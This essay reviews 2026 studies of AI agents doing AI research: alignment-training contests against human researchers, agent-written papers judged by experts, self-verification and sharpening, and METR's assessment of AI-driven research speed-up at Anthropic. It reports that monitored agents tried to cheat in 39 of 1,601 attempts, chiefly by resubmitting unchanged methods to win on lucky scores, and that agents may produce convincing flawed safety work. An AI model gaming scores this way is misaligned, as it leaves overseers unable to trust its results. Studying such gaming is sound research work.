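Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied new training methods rather than faster code. They chose ten faults in models' behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). This is another self-reported result, because Chen and Kirchner worked on the study at Anthropic, Chen as a research fellow, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

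For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and reuse the code. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

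The score combines three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues calculate the normalized gain c_b on each benchmark b, as in SkillsBench, and then take the geometric mean:

$$S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}.$$

A method that closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 26%, below the ordinary average of 33%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, it scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

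The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues turned each idea into code, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

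The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three faults, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, they took an average of 8.6 hours.

### Why this isn't a direct comparison

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault over 48 hours, or about three an hour. If they worked at a steady pace, they needed around 27 attempts to pass the best human idea on the four harder faults. The human researchers might also have done much better with 27 attempts.

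The agents' best score is also partly luck. Suppose every method were equally good, and random variation in training and scoring had a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 150 methods, each scored once, would land about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The best of four human ideas, each averaged over three runs, would gain far less from luck:

$$2.6 \times 3 \approx 8 \text{ points}, \qquad 1.03 \times \frac{3}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 2 \text{ points}.$$

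Assuming a variation of 3 points, the agents would appear 6 points better without being better, though the real variation may be smaller or larger. Luck can't explain all of the agents' results, because the top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But that test compared the agents' methods with no training, not with the human ideas.

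Price is a stronger argument for the agents. Five agents cost about $4 an hour each, or roughly $128 for 6.4 hours, excluding the cost of the chips. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine the results.

The agents relied heavily on human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and in a single test, removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same human papers, so this shows only that one more human idea made little difference.

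The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues report for the ten faults came from a cheating attempt.

In another experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations that test for all ten faults. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The agent needed only about 2,400 examples to get that close. However, it had optimised for the same test, while Anthropic's training has to cover much more than ten faults.

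### Two open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions that had no benchmark. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built to handle. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

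Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, open internet access, $3,000 for model fees and separate credit for chips. It did all the engineering. It also reviewed the literature, fixed broken chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. When asked beforehand, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

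The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. The reviewers criticised hand-picked data, unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. In the study on tables, the agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the problems that human reviewers raised, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

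A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had most of the same problems, although GPT-5.6 Sol used a dataset with real changes, whereas Claude had mostly simulated them. GPT-5.6 Sol also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They published the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check their judgement. No human researchers competed under the same six-day limit, so the study measures agents against the standard of a publishable paper, which a good researcher might also miss in a week.

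Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention one that scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, out of three submitted, and another that a main conference accepted after people helped prepare the manuscript. They don't consider this strong evidence, because reviewers often disagree and a developer can submit many papers but report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

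### What separates the successes from the failures

Another Anthropic experiment helps isolate the cause, because it combined an open question with a numerical score. AI agents had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak model's own performance, and the highest was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours for about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

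| Test | What the agents could measure | Result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Running time | 52 times as fast, against 4 times for a person in 4–8 hours | Anthropic, on its own models |
| Speedrun, August 2026 | Steps to a fixed accuracy | 2,726, against 2,600 for the human record | Prime Intellect, on other companies' models |
| Faults in small models | Three to five benchmark scores | Beat the best first ideas on seven faults out of seven | Chen and colleagues, on Anthropic's model |
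| Supervision by a weak model | Share of the gap closed | 97%, against 23% for two people | Anthropic, on its own models |
| Two unpublished questions | No score, only AI reviews | Two rejections | Kirgis and colleagues, on Anthropic's model |

A measurable goal seems to matter most. The agents designed their own experiments in the last two tests in the table, but only the first of those tests let them see whether each experiment had brought them closer to the goal. Without a score, an agent has to judge whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study misjudged this.

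Small trials help because agents can make more bad guesses before running out of compute. Prime Intellect's runs in May used about 1.4 chip hours each (14,000 chip hours over 10,000 runs), and a method in Chen and colleagues' study took half an hour on one chip. By contrast, one late experiment in the personas study took nine hours on three chips. But cost can't be the main reason for the two rejections, because the agents stopped with money left.

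The starting point also matters. In the speedrun, the agents had working code and Prime Intellect told them that a better method existed, so they had reason to keep looking. The agents given open questions had no such assurance. PostTrainBench also has a clear score and a known target, but its agents still trail the official models overall, so these conditions make success more likely without guaranteeing it.

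A good score also doesn't guarantee a good method. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't work on others, so they used several. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some safety research has no reliable score, and that agents could produce convincing work on it with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, experts who had spent months on the same questions caught the errors, but most new research won't have such a reviewer.

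Models may be getting better at judging what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step while working with Claude, and asked models to suggest a step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This selection favoured the models because it included only human choices that had gone badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

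## What do these gaps say about AI improving itself?

The gaps between human-written and AI-written material are weak evidence about whether AI can keep improving itself. Each gap compares how much the two kinds of material improve a model once, but continued self-improvement requires the improved model to then write something better. The most direct evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. AI probably caused most of the speedup, but it could look the same even if it would fade without new people, chips and data.

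### One improvement or a loop

Recursive self-improvement usually means a loop in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version does the next round. For the loop to work, the material the system writes has to help, the improved system has to write better material, and the gains must not fade too quickly.

Suppose the first round raises a score by 10 points, on a scale with no upper limit, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total approaches

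$$10 + 10r + 10r^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-r}.$$

If each gain is half the previous one (r = 0.5), the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however long the loop runs. If the gains stay equal, the total grows steadily, and if they increase, it accelerates.

| Each gain compared with the last | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large (r = 0.5) | 15 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
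| Equal (r = 1) | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 20% larger (r = 1.2) | 22 | 74.4 | 259.6 |

After two rounds, a loop whose gains are about to stop and one whose gains are about to accelerate have such similar totals that a small experiment could easily confuse them. Skill∞ revised its own guide only once, so its 4.8-point gain can't show what a second revision would add. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for longer and gained 30 points, compared with 19 when the starting agent made every edit. Up to 11 of the 30 points may therefore come from real feedback, in which improved agents make better edits.

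Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for feedback of very different strengths. Some count any feedback from better models to faster model-building, while others require growth that keeps speeding up or needs no humans, according to two economists at METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. Their note discusses *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham and colleagues (2026) avoid the term and break the feedback into separate effects. In an invented example, a 10% improvement in models makes research 5% faster, which improves the next models by 2%, so the ratio of the second improvement to the first (r) is 0.2. The two economists are least certain about how much better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

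A gain also has to carry over to the next round. A survey on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *递归自我改进* (2026), excludes models that get a better answer by thinking for longer, because the next task starts with the same model as before. In one analysis it reports, checking the changes took 74.8% to 93.6% of a loop's total cost, and simple alternatives used about two-thirds fewer tokens.

### Can a model learn from its own memory?

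Information theory supplies an argument against self-improvement. Let X be the facts that matter for a task, W a model's weights, and Y a text that the model writes from memory. Y depends on X only through W, so by a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality,

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;W).$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that has never seen a company's rules for approving invoices can write 100 pages about invoices, but training on those pages won't teach it the rules. New information has to come from the environment, a verifier or another author.

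A verifier that returns only "pass" or "fail" supplies at most one bit of information per check. If the model passes 10% of the time, the average is about 0.47 bits, because most checks return the expected fail, which adds little information. An error message or a data file can hold thousands of bits. This fits the results of Ni and colleagues, whose analyst model usually produced better skills when it could open the files and see the correct answer than when it could only read the log.

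But a model may lack things other than information. Writing down that 8,051 is 83 × 97 adds no information in the technical sense, because the factors follow from the number itself, but it saves the next reader a search. A skill can likewise store a script that took hours to debug, or remind an agent of something it knows but wouldn't think to use. On SkillsBench's flood-risk task, the models had probably read about the right statistical distribution during training, but they almost always failed without a skill that named it.

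The experiments partly support both arguments. Skills written in one pass involve little computation and no feedback, and on average they didn't help. CoEvoSkills gained 30 points from its surrogate verifier, a session that had no access to the real tests, so much of that gain came from extra work on information the system already had. But the system also got new information by running code and receiving pass-or-fail results from the real verifier.

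Reed (2026) takes the information argument further in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He believes that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that slow interaction with the real world is the only such source. Absolute Zero is a partial counterexample, since its model improved by practising on problems it had invented, with only Python to check the answers. Reed's argument is more convincing outside software, because a short Python program runs in a fraction of a second, while it can take years to learn whether a drug works.

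### When a model checks better than it answers

A model can improve without any outside help if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the possible improvement the generation-verification gap. The model f answers a question x many times and gives each answer y a score û(x, y). A function w turns the scores into weights, for example by keeping only the highest-scoring answers. The reweighted model and the gap are

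$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}(x,y)), \qquad \text{gap} = J(f_w) - J(f),$$

where J is the average true quality of a model's answers. Training the model on the selected answers can then store the improvement in its weights.

The arithmetic is the same as for filtering synthetic data, but here the model checks its own answers. If a share p of its answers are right, and it accepts a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, the gap is

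$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} - p,$$

which is positive only if a is greater than b. With p = 40%, a = 70% and b = 50%, the accepted answers are right 48.3% of the time, a gain of 8.3 points. If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, it gains nothing. This is likely for many isolated facts, such as the date of a minor battle, because checking the date takes the same knowledge as stating it.

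Larger models don't always have larger gaps. In a test on school arithmetic, Song and colleagues measured the gap as a share of the room left for improvement. When they combined all their checking methods, the gap was 9.1% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 6.1% for one with 72 billion. It was negative for the two sizes in between, so those models would have done better without the filter. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the gap was positive for all four, but never more than 2.5%. Song and colleagues also found that repeating the process stopped helping after two or three rounds.

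*Self-Improvement in Language Models*, by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), explains how such gains are possible without new information. It defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain about. If r_self is the model's own score for an answer, the ideal sharpened model gives

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A model might give the right answer 30% of the time and five wrong answers 14% of the time each. Sharpening would then raise its accuracy from 30% to 100%. But if one wrong answer came up 45% of the time, sharpening would lower the accuracy from 30% to zero. The method therefore works only where the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability tend to be right, as *Self-Improvement in Language Models* reports for many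 settings.

The model also has to generate the answer it would rate highest. If that answer comes up in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including it. If it comes up in 0.01% of attempts, the chance is 1%. Finding such rare answers takes a lot of computation, and training on them means the model doesn't have to repeat the search. The precise reply to the information argument is therefore that the knowledge was already in the weights, but using it took a lot of computation.

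Sharpening also stops helping once a model reliably gives the answers it is most certain about, because the same score can't improve it any further. That would explain why the gains in *Mind the Gap* stopped. A more recent method called Self-Rewriting, in which a model edits its own weights, seems to keep working for longer. According to 虎嗅网, a model with 27 billion weights improved for eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 points on unseen mathematics problems, while smaller models didn't benefit or got worse. Eight rounds is long for this research, but a loop with r = 0.5 would also improve in each of its first eight rounds.

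### What a human lead measures

A human-written skill can beat a model-written one by 10 points because its author reasoned better, knew something about the trade that the model didn't, or knew how the test worked. The gap would likely change differently as models improve, depending on which of these caused it.

If people lead because they reason better, stronger models should close the gap even with no new information. PostTrainBench comes closest to this pattern, since newer agents have closed much more of the gap to the official models than older ones did. But some of that progress may come from better knowledge of answer formats. SkillLens also gives some reason to doubt the prediction, because the models that solved the most tasks were often not the best at writing skills.

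If humans' lead comes from knowledge of a trade, better reasoning won't remove it. A model can't deduce which of two accounting codes a particular bank prefers. The lead should last until the model gets the bank's documents or enough practice with feedback, and could then disappear quickly. In CoEvoSkills, for example, reading background documents raised the model's pass rate even without a skill.

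If human-written material scores higher because its author knew the test, the lead comes from that knowledge rather than from human authorship. It should disappear on tasks that neither the human nor the model has seen, and a model with the same access should match it. In the Skill∞ study, the model did this on the 3D-scene task by reading the program that generates the correct files.

SkillsBench can't separate these causes, because the people who wrote the curated skills may have had all three advantages. The cause matters for predictions about self-improvement, because a self-improvement loop can close a gap in reasoning by itself but needs outside information to close a gap in trade knowledge. Closing a gap in test knowledge would raise the benchmark score but improve little else.

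### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI companies are a better place to look for a loop, because their models help to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the work in August. The figure had been below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

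"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. One Claude model studied how staff and Claude did each type of task, and another rated the level of automation. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Because a Claude model did the rating, a bias in that model could skew the ratings for every category in the same direction.

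The index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to research speed. At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code submissions involve very little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网.

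Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings two years of progress. In August, the company said publicly that it had not reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document stated this with less certainty. Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

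METR carried out that review during an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

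Outsiders can't check that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had invited METR in, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions on the grounds that the details would help other companies go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical and points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

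Part of the evidence that METR could publish came from staff, who estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because METR's own research shows that people struggle to answer these questions accurately.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said the model hadn't met the company's threshold but called this uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the second relied on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

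### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Rodriguez describes a line of benchmark scores that became about twice as steep around October 2025. That doesn't establish that the gains are growing from round to round. If the line has been straight since then, the monthly gain is larger than before but constant, which could result from a one-off improvement in how Anthropic uses AI. A self-sustaining loop should make the line bend upwards again, but a single year of scores leaves very little time to see a second bend. METR does think that AI's contribution grew over the year.

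Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. In a second essay on 30 November, he wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that such warnings also help sell Anthropic's products and shares. The warnings could still be true, but this is a reason to want independent evidence. METR's findings broadly support Amodei's claim that AI has already sped up progress.

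The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees about where this leads. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no signs of acceleration, but he published in September, before METR's report, and that claim now looks wrong, at least at Anthropic.

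METR's figures allow a rough estimate of r. In a fading loop, r is the share of all gains that earlier gains produced. At r = 0.5, for example, the first round supplies 10 of the 20 points and feedback supplies the other 10. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then

$$r \approx \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{1.9} \approx 0.38.$$

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up would put r between 0.18 and 0.53. The loop sustains itself at r = 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2. On this calculation, the feedback is probably stronger than Naam thought but still well short of sustaining itself. The calculation assumes the loop has settled at a constant strength and leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025, so the true value of r could be higher.

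The same numbers also suggest that returns to research diminish steeply. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI must have made research much more than twice as fast, because AI assistance doesn't directly add chips or data and the easiest discoveries come first. If staff really are 12 times as productive and progress is only 1.9 times as fast, doubling productivity speeds up progress by about 20%. The returns are unlikely to be quite that poor, because staff probably overestimate their gains and the newest model hasn't been in use all year. Linch takes the gap between productivity and progress as a sign of how much AI already does, but it also supports Naam's argument, because strongly diminishing returns make a self-improvement loop harder to sustain.

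A low r today doesn't guarantee a low r next year. Cunningham and colleagues consider several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but the note from METR doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year, but judged that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. If models learn to make such contributions, r could rise quickly.

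OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The threshold classifies what a model can do, so meeting it doesn't provide a second estimate of how much faster research is going.

Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. This would make each round of self-improvement slightly longer, but it wouldn't change how much models gain from each round.
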